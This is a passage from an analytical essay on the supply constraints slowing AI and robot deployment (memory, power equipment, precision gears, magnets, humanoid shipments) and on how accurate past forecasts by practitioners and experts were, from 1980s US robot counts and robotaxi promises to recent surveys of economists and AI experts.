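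The February forecast for 2026 was close to the December one, probably because existing plants had largely determined that year's supply. The 2027 forecast changed from a small recovery to a steep fall. In February, IDC expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 (Lamba, 2026, *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge*). By December, it expected no relief before the second half of 2028, which moved the expected end of the shortage back by at least a year (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

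IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity. New capacity will probably go to AI and servers first. IDC expects the average phone to cost 28.7% more in 2026 than in 2025, and another 16.5% more in 2027. PC prices should rise 15.7% in 2027.

For a factory, a delivery delay matters more than a price increase. Suppose the computer in the bracket plant's $20,000 vision system costs $4,000. A 15.7% increase adds about $630, which savings from the robot in the payback calculation would cover in two and a half days. But if the supplier can't get memory, the computer may arrive too late for the August shutdown.

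### Transformers, turbines and the grid

Data centres also need electricity, and the equipment that supplies it comes from industries that had grown slowly for decades. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US lead time at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. Prices of large power transformers had risen by about 77% since 2019. A large power transformer ordered in mid-2025 would arrive around the end of 2027 after an average wait, so 2025 lead times still limit which data centres can open next year.

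Buyers of gas turbines face a similar queue. GE Vernova, one of three large makers, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, or about four years of production at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026. Its managers, like TSMC's, were wary of expanding too far. Turbine makers had built too much capacity for a boom in gas power around 2000, and orders then collapsed.

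Getting a grid connection can take longer than getting the equipment. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008. Much of that time is spent studying each plant's effect on the network and agreeing who pays for upgrades. AI might speed up the studies, but it would not settle who pays.

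Some developers have avoided the wait for grid power by generating their own. When Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX) opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024, it used truck-mounted gas turbines because the grid couldn't yet supply enough power. The first part opened in a disused factory about four months after work began. The turbines polluted the surrounding area, and local residents and environmental groups objected.

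These workarounds explain how data centres have grown so quickly despite the queues. The largest now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Money has also limited growth less than many expected. Epoch AI found that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's expansion. That may change, since Epoch AI also projected that capital spending by five of the biggest builders, including Microsoft and Amazon, would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

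### The plans that suppliers doubted

In the winter of 2023–24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the headquarters of the chip supplier TSMC and said it would take $7 trillion and many years to build the 36 chip plants and additional data centres he wanted. Metz and Mickle's *Behind OpenAI’s Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity* (*The New York Times*, September 2024) bases its account on nine people close to OpenAI's discussions. One person briefed on the meeting said that TSMC's executives found the idea so absurd that they began calling Altman a "podcasting bro". Tom's Hardware repeated the remark in *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as ‘podcasting bro’*. The nickname rests on an anonymous, second-hand account, so it is less certain than TSMC's caution, which is visible in its budgets.

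TSMC spent about $30 billion a year on plant and equipment in 2023 and 2024, then $41 billion in 2025. Because plants take so long to build, its 2024 spending largely determines how many chips it can make in 2026 and 2027. Its customers are now short of those chips, partly because TSMC misjudged demand.

TSMC's executives have been more accurate so far about the number of plants. The 18 or 19 now planned are about half of Altman's 36, and some of them will do packaging. But $7 trillion no longer looks absurd as a total for chips and data centres together. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is nearly $1 trillion a year, so even without further growth the industry would spend $7 trillion in a little over seven years.

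TSMC's caution made business sense, because a chip maker that builds too little loses some sales but can charge more for the rest. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC kept 66% of its revenue after production costs, and its profit was 69% higher than a year earlier. A chip maker that builds too much is left with empty plants that cost tens of billions of dollars. Suppliers' forecasts are therefore likely to err on the low side, as plant managers' forecasts probably do.

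AI companies have made the opposite mistake about individual sites. In 2024 OpenAI proposed data centres of five gigawatts each, about the output of five nuclear reactors. A Japanese official reportedly laughed at the idea, and the head of the power company Constellation Energy had heard that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted five to seven of them, according to Fortune (2024). Two years later no site was close to that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach five gigawatts around September 2028, so sites of that size may prove possible, though later than OpenAI's proposal suggested.

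In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had postponed completion of some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle denied any delay to the sites it needed to meet its contract.

Total computing grew quickly anyway because it doesn't depend on any one site. If a data centre opens eight months late, its chips can often go to another. A factory that needs a specific robot for a specific line doesn't have that flexibility.

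### Gears, magnets and batteries

A humanoid robot needs many more joints than an ordinary robot arm. The Optimus humanoid that Tesla showed in 2022 had 28 motor-driven joints, not counting the hands. Half of them turned, using strain-wave gears, in which a thin, flexible steel ring slips by a tooth or two per turn inside a rigid one, giving great force with almost no play. The other half pushed and pulled, using roller screws, in which small threaded rollers turn around a threaded shaft and move it in and out. Makers have to grind both kinds of part to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, on specialised machines that also have lead times.

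A rough calculation shows when these parts would become scarce. The about 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024 had some 3.3 million joints, assuming six each. Making 100,000 humanoids a year with 28 joints each would take another 2.8 million, nearly doubling demand for robot joints. The 2025 level of about 13,000 humanoids required only 364,000. So the problem with precision parts in 2025 was probably price more than scarcity. Some Chinese makers also avoid these parts by using simpler gears and stronger motors, which cost less but position the limbs less precisely.

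Rare-earth magnets have been a harder limit, because China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. The small, powerful motors in a robot's joints use these magnets, which often contain a little dysprosium or terbium to keep their strength when hot. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Later that month Musk told investors that the controls had affected Optimus and that China wanted an assurance that the magnets had no military use. Buyers can't get a licence by paying more. They can redesign their motors to use less of the restricted metals, or wait for magnet plants elsewhere, but both take years.

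Batteries are plentiful. The 2022 Optimus robot carried a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, so a million of them would need about as many cells as 38,000 typical electric cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries. The robot is limited by how long one charge lasts. At an average draw of 500 watts, the battery runs for about four and a half hours, so a plant that wants the robot for two shifts needs spare batteries or a second robot.

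According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China, however, is ahead in factory robots and magnets. So an American company with plenty of computing can still run out of motors, and a Chinese robot maker may be short of chips to train its models.

### Humanoids announced and delivered

In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, though he thought it would probably make only several thousand. In the spring he spoke of 5,000. The research firm Omdia estimated that Tesla shipped about 150, or 3% of the lower target. Figure announced a factory in March 2025 that could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and Omdia estimated that it also shipped about 150 in 2025.

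Most of Tesla's shortfall had causes other than the magnet controls. Press reports attributed it to the hands and forearms, which engineers were still redesigning while finished bodies sat without them. The robot was also not yet useful enough to justify mass production. In January 2026 Musk said Optimus was not doing any significant work in Tesla's factories.

Chinese companies did much better. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, had aimed to make up to 5,000 robots in 2025, and Omdia estimated that it shipped about 5,200. Unitree reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids, though Omdia counted 4,200. Omdia estimated that all makers worldwide shipped about 13,000, roughly 2% of the number of industrial robots installed in a year. Many of these humanoids went to universities, entertainers and centres that record training data rather than to factories.

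The plans for 2026 are much larger. Unitree's founder expected to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids, and Tesla said it would replace its Model S and Model X lines in Fremont with a factory that could eventually build a million Optimus robots a year. Full-year counts won't be available until early 2027. Based on the 2025 record, forecasters should put more trust in targets from companies already shipping in volume, and heavily discount figures for what a future factory could make.

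### What money could and could not speed up

Builders have overcome shortages by spending more when they could use a substitute or pay for more of the same work. Developers rented generators while they waited for grid connections, and they outbid phone makers for memory. TSMC moved quickly to expand chip packaging, which needs simpler plants than chipmaking does.

Money has done much less to speed up steps that follow a fixed sequence or need a government's permission. TSMC can start more chip plants at once, but it can't finish each one much sooner. A higher bid for a transformer mostly changes who gets it first, at least until manufacturers finish new factories. Export licences depend on trade politics.

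Skilled installers are scarce, and money relieves the shortage only slowly. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025 because too few people there knew how to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Robot integrators also seem to be in short supply, and their number in Hungary grew by only about 5% a year up to 2021. Some of those firms probably also hired more staff, so their capacity may have grown faster than that, but it would have to grow enormously to keep up with the supply of computing.

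## How accurate have practitioners' own forecasts been?

People who install machines for a living know how long commissioning takes and how hard it is to find an integrator, so we would expect them to make better forecasts than other people. The early 1980s provide a good test because several practitioners forecast the same thing, the number of robots in US factories in 1990.

### US robots in 1990

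Hunt and Hunt (1983) collected the forecasts in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* while estimating how many jobs robots would eliminate. They were economists at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research centre in Michigan, and neither sold nor used robots. They added their own forecast and estimated that US factories had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982.

The outcome comes from *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*, an Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times in September 1991, which gives 37,000 robots for the United States and 176,000 for Japan. The last column of the table shows how fast the total would have had to grow each year from the end of 1982 to the end of 1990.

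| Forecaster | Robots forecast for 1990 | Multiple of the 1991 count | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Engelberger, president of the robot maker Unimation | 150,000 | 4.1 | 47% |
| Manufacturing engineers' Delphi survey | 150,000 | 4.1 | 47% |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 3.3 | 43% |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | About 95,000 | 2.6 | 39% |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 | 35–39% |
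| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 | 28–39% |
| Count in September 1991 | 37,000 | 1 | 23% |

Every forecast was too high, including the low end of both ranges, although Hunt and Hunt had called 50,000 a minimum. The total for 1990 itself was probably a little below 37,000, which would make the errors slightly larger.

The Delphi survey's forecast may deserve a better score. The University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers ran the survey, which polled experts in rounds and showed them the group's answers between rounds. Hunt and Hunt's table lists the panel's forecast as 150,000 robots, but their text has "well over 100,000", and the panel's sales figures fit a lower total. If sales grow by a fraction g every year, the total ever sold is about the last year's sales multiplied by (1 + g) / g. Engelberger expected sales of 40,000 robots in 1990 after growth of 35%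 a year, which gives 40,000 × 1.35 / 0.35, or about 154,000, close to his forecast of 150,000. The Delphi panel's 33,333 sales and 45% growth give about 107,000. On that figure, the panel's forecast was 2.9 times too high.

The sales forecasts missed by more. Conigliaro, Aron and the Delphi panel all expected 1990 sales of about $2 billion in 1980 dollars. Manufacturers ordered $517 million of robots from US companies that year, or roughly $330 million in 1980 dollars, so these forecasts were about six times too high. The forecasts of the total number of robots came closer because sales grew nearly as fast as expected until 1985 and then stopped growing.

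*Robots Take Over Automotive Plant Floors* reports about 110,000 robots in US plants shortly after 2000, and Assembly Magazine published the trade association's estimate of 160,000 in early 2006. American factories therefore reached the association's upper forecast about ten years late and Engelberger's about fifteen years late.

People outside the industry did far worse. Two futurists, Cetron and O'Toole, predicted up to 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, which would have been 40 for every robot in the country. *Newsweek* printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be making robots. According to the US Commerce Department's 1991 *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, the surviving American robot makers had 1,345 employees in 1989. Robot manufacturers told Hunt and Hunt at the time that they deplored such predictions, so their experience had some value in judging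 forecasts.

Extrapolating past growth would have predicted the number of robots at the end of 1990 more accurately than any of the five forecasts by practitioners and analysts. *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) gives counts that rise from 200 robots in April 1970 to about 5,500 in December 1981, or 33% a year. Nine more years at that rate would have given about 70,000 robots. Starting from the trade association's lower count of 4,700 for 1981, the growth rate is 31% and the result about 53,000. Both results are too high because growth slowed down. The practitioners had expected it to speed up.

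### Whether buyers did better than sellers

The Delphi survey doesn't support the idea that buyers make more cautious forecasts than sellers. Between 36 and 60 people took part, up to 90% of them from companies that used robots. Even on the lower reading, their forecast was higher than that of the trade association, which represented both makers and users. The panellists were probably automation engineers who were as keen on robots as the sellers, since a plant manager with no interest in robots would have had little reason to join.

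General Motors, the largest buyer of robots, had 302 in its own plants in 1980 and planned to have 5,000 in 1985 and 14,000 in 1990, which is growth of 47% a year over the decade. At first it ran ahead of the plan. In September 1985 Richard Beecher, who coordinated GM's robot purchases, expected about 10,000 robots in its plants or on order by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*. He said GM had also raised its 1990 estimate from 20,000.

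A reliable count of GM's robots in 1990 is hard to find, but sales figures allow a rough estimate. GM had 1,758 robots in April 1982. The industry shipped about 20,600 in the United States from 1983 to 1986, and GM accounted for around 40% of the market, or about 8,200. That would have given it roughly 10,000 at the end of 1986. To reach 14,000 by 1990, GM would have needed another 1,000 a year, perhaps a fifth of the reduced market. This is possible even though GM had cancelled orders. More than 20,000 is very unlikely, because that would have been over half of all the robots in the country.

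So GM's original plan may have been quite accurate, while its revision at the height of the boom was much too high. But GM could meet the plan by buying robots, and the trouble at its Hamtramck plant showed that installed robots might not produce much. The plan also relied on assembly, a job robots could barely do. GM had 17 assembly robots in 1980 and wanted 5,000 in 1990, with three-quarters of those to be installed after 1985.

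GMF Robotics, a joint venture of GM and the Japanese company Fanuc, was the seller closest to GM and did no better. In 1985 it aimed for sales of $500 million by 1990 and at least 27% of the market, which implied a total market of up to about $1.85 billion. In 1990 it sold $223 million, about 43% of the $517 million market. It beat its market share target but missed its sales target by more than half. By 1987 its president, Eric Mittelstadt, expected industry sales to fall that year and then stay nearly flat until 1989, Tech Monitor reported. Two years earlier he had been planning for a fivefold rise from GMF's 1984 sales. His forecasts seem to have followed incoming orders.

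### What researchers expected at the time

Ayres and Miller, of Carnegie Mellon University, asked companies what share of various factory jobs robots could do and based their estimates on 16 replies. They calculated that robots already on sale could in theory replace about 1 million of the 8 million machine operators and similar workers in US manufacturing, and that robots with simple vision or touch could replace 3 million. They thought this would take at least twenty years, and that it was "conceivable" that robots would replace almost all of these workers by 2025.

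Hunt and Hunt objected that an estimate of what robots could do at some undefined date was a poor guide for training programmes, and they were right that it was vague. But the warning that the change would take at least twenty years held up well. If each robot replaced one worker on each of two shifts, as Hunt and Hunt assumed, the 110,000 robots in use around 2001 did 220,000 jobs, far fewer than the 1 million that Ayres and Miller had thought possible with 1981 technology. On the same assumption, the 2023 density of 295 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees means that robots did about six jobs for every hundred employees. The speculation about 2025 was far off, though "conceivable" is too weak to count as a forecast.

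In this case the researchers allowed more time for adoption than the robot makers did. Like the AI Impacts survey, Ayres and Miller asked what was technically possible, but they also separately estimated the delay before adoption.

Four years earlier, the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement agency, had brought together researchers, robot makers and users for a workshop. *NBS/RIA Robotics Research Workshop* (Evans, Albus and Barbera, 1978) recorded the views of the 31 participants, who included Engelberger and GM's Beecher. The workshop included a two-round Delphi survey and smaller group discussions of particular jobs.

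| Milestone | Who forecast it | Forecast date | What later accounts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots with simple vision on sale | Whole panel | 1978 | On sale by 1980 |
| Touch sensors on half of new robots | Whole panel | 1983 | Very few sensors in industrial use in 1981 |
| Robots assembling small parts cost-effectively | Robot makers | 1979–1982 | Only laboratory and pilot use in 1983 |
| Robots picking parts from a jumbled bin at a competitive cost | A university researcher | 1982 | Still "exceeding difficult" in 1981 |
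| Simple vision on half of new robots | Whole panel | 1990 | Some in use at GM and Ford in 1987 |

The panel's date for the first vision systems was nearly right, but its dates for ordinary use and for tasks that required a robot to handle loose parts were years too early. The participants used "simple vision" to mean detecting edges, holes and corners, which researchers had already demonstrated, but putting a vision system on half of all new robots required thousands of buyers to need one.

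Some of the most accurate remarks came from sceptics. The group on loading machine tools, which included an engineer from the aluminium company Alcoa, believed that the vision needed for bin picking would not be affordable soon. One panellist suspected from the bland consensus that "few really know what is needed" because hardly anyone had tried the jobs. Another wrote that estimates of how fast robots would arrive had been far too high, and probably still were.

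That last warning was right about 1990 but wrong about the years before it. On average, the panel forecast sales of 1,300 robots in 1980, 3,300 in 1985 and 12,200 in 1990. Conigliaro estimated actual 1980 sales at 1,450, close to the forecast. For 1985, the Chicago Fed's *Robots* (1987) gives 6,209 from the trade association and 5,466 from the Commerce Department, far more than the panel expected. According to BXA, orders in the third quarter of 1990 came to 1,236 robots. That suggests about 5,000 for the year, fewer than half the panel's figure, because growth had stopped when the panel expected it to continue.

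Production engineers could be much further off. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) quotes a Delphi survey by an international body of production engineering researchers. The median forecast for complete factories running automatically under one central computer was 1985. At the start of that year, the United States had 46 flexible manufacturing systems, each of which automated only a group of machines. Baudin, a manufacturing consultant, points out that the panel was also wrong to expect a central computer, because smaller computers were already taking over control of factory machines.

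### Why the robot forecasts ran high

BXA attributes the slow growth partly to early American robots, which were often too complicated, and to sellers and buyers who expected unrealistic gains in productivity. Japan, Sweden and West Germany had developed robots because workers were scarce, while American manufacturers had plenty of unskilled and semi-skilled workers who cost less than the machines. Many American plants also had older machinery that was hard to connect to robots, and BXA thought unions tended to oppose automation.

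People disagreed about why sales were poor. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago reported that some robots were expensive and needed frequent maintenance because researchers had tried to mimic human abilities instead of applying simpler machines to factory jobs. Many people who worked on the technology blamed manufacturers for being too conservative. Simpler, cheaper Japanese robots sold well in the United States, which supports the bank's account, and by 1989 imports supplied at least 63% of the US market. But Americans still bought far fewer robots than the Japanese did, so the robots' flaws can't fully explain the poor sales.

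Forecasters in 1982 could have known about the cheap labour and the old machinery. Hunt and Hunt knew about most of the obstacles. They listed a shortage of engineers with robot experience, the price of more than $1 million for a system of four to six robots, and the need to rearrange the factory around the machines. They also expected companies to demand that a robot pay for itself within two or three years, and thought small firms would not take the risk. The chairman of Prab Robots, a manufacturer, wrote in 1981 that the technology was already more than American industry could readily absorb.

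Hunt and Hunt made the lowest forecast as a result, and it was still too high. They could tell from their list of obstacles that adoption would be slower than the industry expected, but not how much slower. They also showed how sensitive the forecast was to the assumed growth rate. Starting from 6,800 robots, growth of 30% a year gives about 55,000 after eight years, and 40% gives about 100,000. Even a forecaster who knows a great deal about factories may not be able to tell which of those rates is more likely.

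The robot industry's dependence on GM made things worse, because the 1982 forecasts had no way to allow for a single buyer cancelling its orders. IndustryWeek's *That Was Then* (2017) quotes Jeff Burnstein, who joined the industry's trade association in 1983, on the stories of failure that followed GM's cancellations. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times reported that other factories had hesitated to buy robots because GM's had disappointed.

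### Experts who underestimated progress

Energy experts made the opposite mistake. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of forecasting the costs of energy technologies. One was expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of likely values, and the other was extending past trends with simple models. For six technologies with both expert forecasts and known costs, they ran the models from various past years and compared both sets of forecasts with 2019 costs.

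The models came in two kinds. Moore's law assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^d

Here r is the saving per doubling and d is the number of doublings. Suppose a solar panel costs $100 and r is 20%. It costs $51 after three doublings and $33 after five. Someone who understands the factory perfectly but expects too little demand will therefore forecast too high a price.

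The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer to the actual costs. But both the experts and the models underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that government policies and market forces changed the energy sector in ways that past data didn't show. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models', which suggests the experts were still overconfident. Projections have continued to underestimate progress. *Clean technology cost projections* describes many published projections as overly pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

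The energy forecasts were about costs, while the robot forecasts were about how many machines factories would install. A low price encourages adoption but doesn't guarantee it. In both cases, a trend line was more accurate than the specialists, though it was still unreliable, overshooting for robots and undershooting for energy.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a more recent test involving AI. Carmakers and technology companies made public promises with dates, often while raising money or trying to reassure investors.

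| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, 2012 | Ordinary people able to use them within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in ride services in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| GM, 2017 | A large robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
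| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Roughly 3,600 cars in total by September 2026 |
| Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with staff in the cars |

Manufacturing experience did not prevent this optimism. Ford and GM had run some of the world's largest plants for a century. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive in 2018, had compared car plants at MIT in the 1980s and found that management mattered more than automation.

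Anyone who predicted in 2019 that a robotaxi service would never work was also wrong, since robotaxis are in routine use by late 2026. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September. Hubbard (2026) calculates from state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

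Waymo still operates far below the scale it promised. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown of its fleet by region, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, and a little over 3,600 across all listed regions. At 51,000 rides a day, the roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles average about 24 rides each, compared with the 50 implied by the 2018 promise. If cars elsewhere are as busy, Waymo gives somewhat under 90,000 rides a day nationally, about 9% of the million it spoke of. The 4 million rides a month suggested in Herger's title would be about 13%.

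The obstacles resemble those in factories. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. In August the state allowed it to expand across 18 California counties, but the company said it would do so gradually. In the third quarter, 47.9% of its miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Its remote staff helped cars about 4 times per 100 rides, and the rate per mile did not fall. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Alphabet's division for Waymo and other ventures took in $372 million that quarter and lost $2.05 billion. Hong's figures don't separate Waymo from the rest, so we can't tell from them whether the robotaxis are close to making money.

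Expanding from the first public driverless rides in Phoenix to service in 14 cities took six years. Most of the promises in the table implied that this would take months.

### When practitioners err high and when they err low

The Delphi panel, made up mostly of buyers, was at least as optimistic as the trade association. Chip makers, who are sellers, expanded too cautiously for the AI boom. This record therefore doesn't fit a simple rule that sellers forecast too high and buyers too low.

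The subject of the forecast explains more of the pattern. Practitioners underestimated how far costs would fall for solar panels and batteries, which factories make in large numbers to a standard design. They overestimated progress on robots and robotaxis, which need separate work in every plant or city before they are useful. Meng and colleagues found a similar split in forecasts of 2030 costs. The model forecasts were lower than the experts' for modular technologies and higher for less modular ones.

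According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts are poor at estimating future costs directly but can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much it must be changed for each customer. Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts for these judgements and used past technologies to convert them into rates of cost reduction. For solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. An integrator may therefore be a better source on how much work the next robot cell will need than on how many cells the country will have in 2035.

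Forecasters who rely on this year's orders will forecast too low at the start of a boom and too high at its peak. The 1977 panel underestimated sales in the boom that was about to start, and GM raised its plan just before the boom ended. Humanoid robot makers now face the same risk, since they have set targets for 2026 and later after a year of rapid growth.

Forecasts also lean cautious or optimistic depending on how much money the forecaster would lose by being wrong. Chip makers plan cautiously because they fear being left with empty plants, while a company that sells shares on the promise of a million robotaxis raises the money before anyone can check whether it delivers them on time.

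Most people who now say AI will be slow to reach factories are plant users, and the older record contains almost no forecasts from this group. The 1980s panels drew on robot makers, analysts and automation engineers. Managers who declined to buy robots weren't asked for forecasts, so their accuracy is unknown. They may have been more accurate than the panels, or they may have underestimated spot welding as badly as the panels overestimated assembly. Today's caution may come partly from watching GM's robots fail. Managers who remember those failures are probably less likely to be misled by a demonstration, but also slower to notice when robots have improved.

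## Do forecasts that give practitioners weight do better?

Nobody asked the managers who declined to buy robots in the 1980s for a forecast, so we can't tell from that history how much weight to give a cautious plant manager. A direct test would be to ask plant managers and AI researchers the same questions about deployment and score both groups once the answers were known.

Each question would need an answer that somebody can count. One might ask for the probability that at least 10% of US car plants will use a humanoid robot on ordinary shifts at the end of 2028, with no supplier staff present. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a researcher gives 60% and a manager gives 20%. The researcher scores 0.16 and the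 manager 0.64 if the event happens, and they score 0.36 and 0.04 if it doesn't. On a single question, the better score mostly goes to whoever leaned the right way, so the test would need dozens of questions, including some about technologies that might spread faster than managers expect.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run studies with much of this design. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), whose 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry, mainly technical staff at AI companies. Neither study has a group of people who run factories.

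Recruiting practitioners would be hard. Karger and colleagues' survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, though it paid $100 an hour. A plant manager in the middle of a product launch would probably be even less likely to finish.

### Growth forecasts by group

Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030 and asked respondents how likely each was. In the slow scenario, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, they wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most thinking and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people. The researchers also told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or integration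 might delay its use.

The average economist gave a 61% chance to the moderate or rapid scenario, and 14% to the rapid one alone. The US economy now grows about 2.4% a year, and the table shows each group's median forecast for that growth rate.

| Group | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | Growth, 2045–49 | Growth, 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
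| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All four groups expect much better AI but hardly any change in growth over the next few years. Economists most often explained this by pointing to slow and uneven adoption, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), some added that robotic factories take years to build and that businesses need time to integrate new tools. So these economists had already allowed for much of what practitioners accuse forecasters of ignoring.

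The study's closest thing to a factory forecast is about jobs. Blue-collar workers now make up about 13% of the American labour force. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects that share to be 8% in 2050, compared with 11% on current expectations. So economists think about three-fifths of today's share would remain twenty years after robots became able to work in any factory. That implies a very long lag, though part of the 8% could be new kinds of manual work.

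### What the experts disagree about

Two economists can disagree about future growth because they have different views about AI progress or about its effect on the economy. Suppose both think that fast AI progress would bring 4% growth and slow progress 2%, but one gives fast progress a 20% chance and the other 80%. Their growth forecasts are 2.4% and 3.6%, and they differ only because of their views about AI progress. Now suppose both give fast progress a 50% chance and still expect 2% growth from slow progress, but one expects fast progress to bring 3% growth and the other 6%. Their forecasts are 2.5% and 4%, and they differ only because of their views about the economy.

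Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' forecasts into one distribution. To measure how much each kind of disagreement contributes to its spread, they divided its variance into four parts. Two parts reflect each economist's own uncertainty, and the other two reflect differences between economists.

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
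| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy, given the pace of AI | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the pace of AI | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI matters roughly fifty times as much for growth in 2030 as disagreement about its pace. The economist Tom Cunningham argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree about AI and mostly agree about the economics.

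Despite this result, economists disagree about the pace of AI progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But the median economist expects growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Raising the chance of slow progress from 17% to 60%, at the expense of the moderate scenario, therefore lowers expected growth by only 0.43 × 0.6, or about 0.26 percentage points. The disagreement has little effect on growth forecasts here because these economists think the pace of AI progress matters little for growth. It would matter more to someone who expects rapid AI progress to transform the economy.

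The scenarios also combine thinking and physical work. Karger and colleagues report that respondents who departed from the descriptions most often assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. If two economists both choose the rapid scenario but only one expects capable robots, the calculation counts their different growth forecasts as a disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small. It could be larger for factories, because it is uncertain whether robots can do the work.

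LEAP's version of the scenario question asks what the average panel member will say in 2030, which is slightly different from asking what will happen. The pseudonymous critic titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably misread the question, and recommended asking directly for the probability of each level of progress. The LEAP team changed the wording but maintained that the problem didn't affect its main findings.

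### How the panel's forecasts have fared

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's forecast dates for artificial general intelligence. It defined this as commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047. The definition leaves out physical work, so these dates don't cover when a robot could replace a machine operator.

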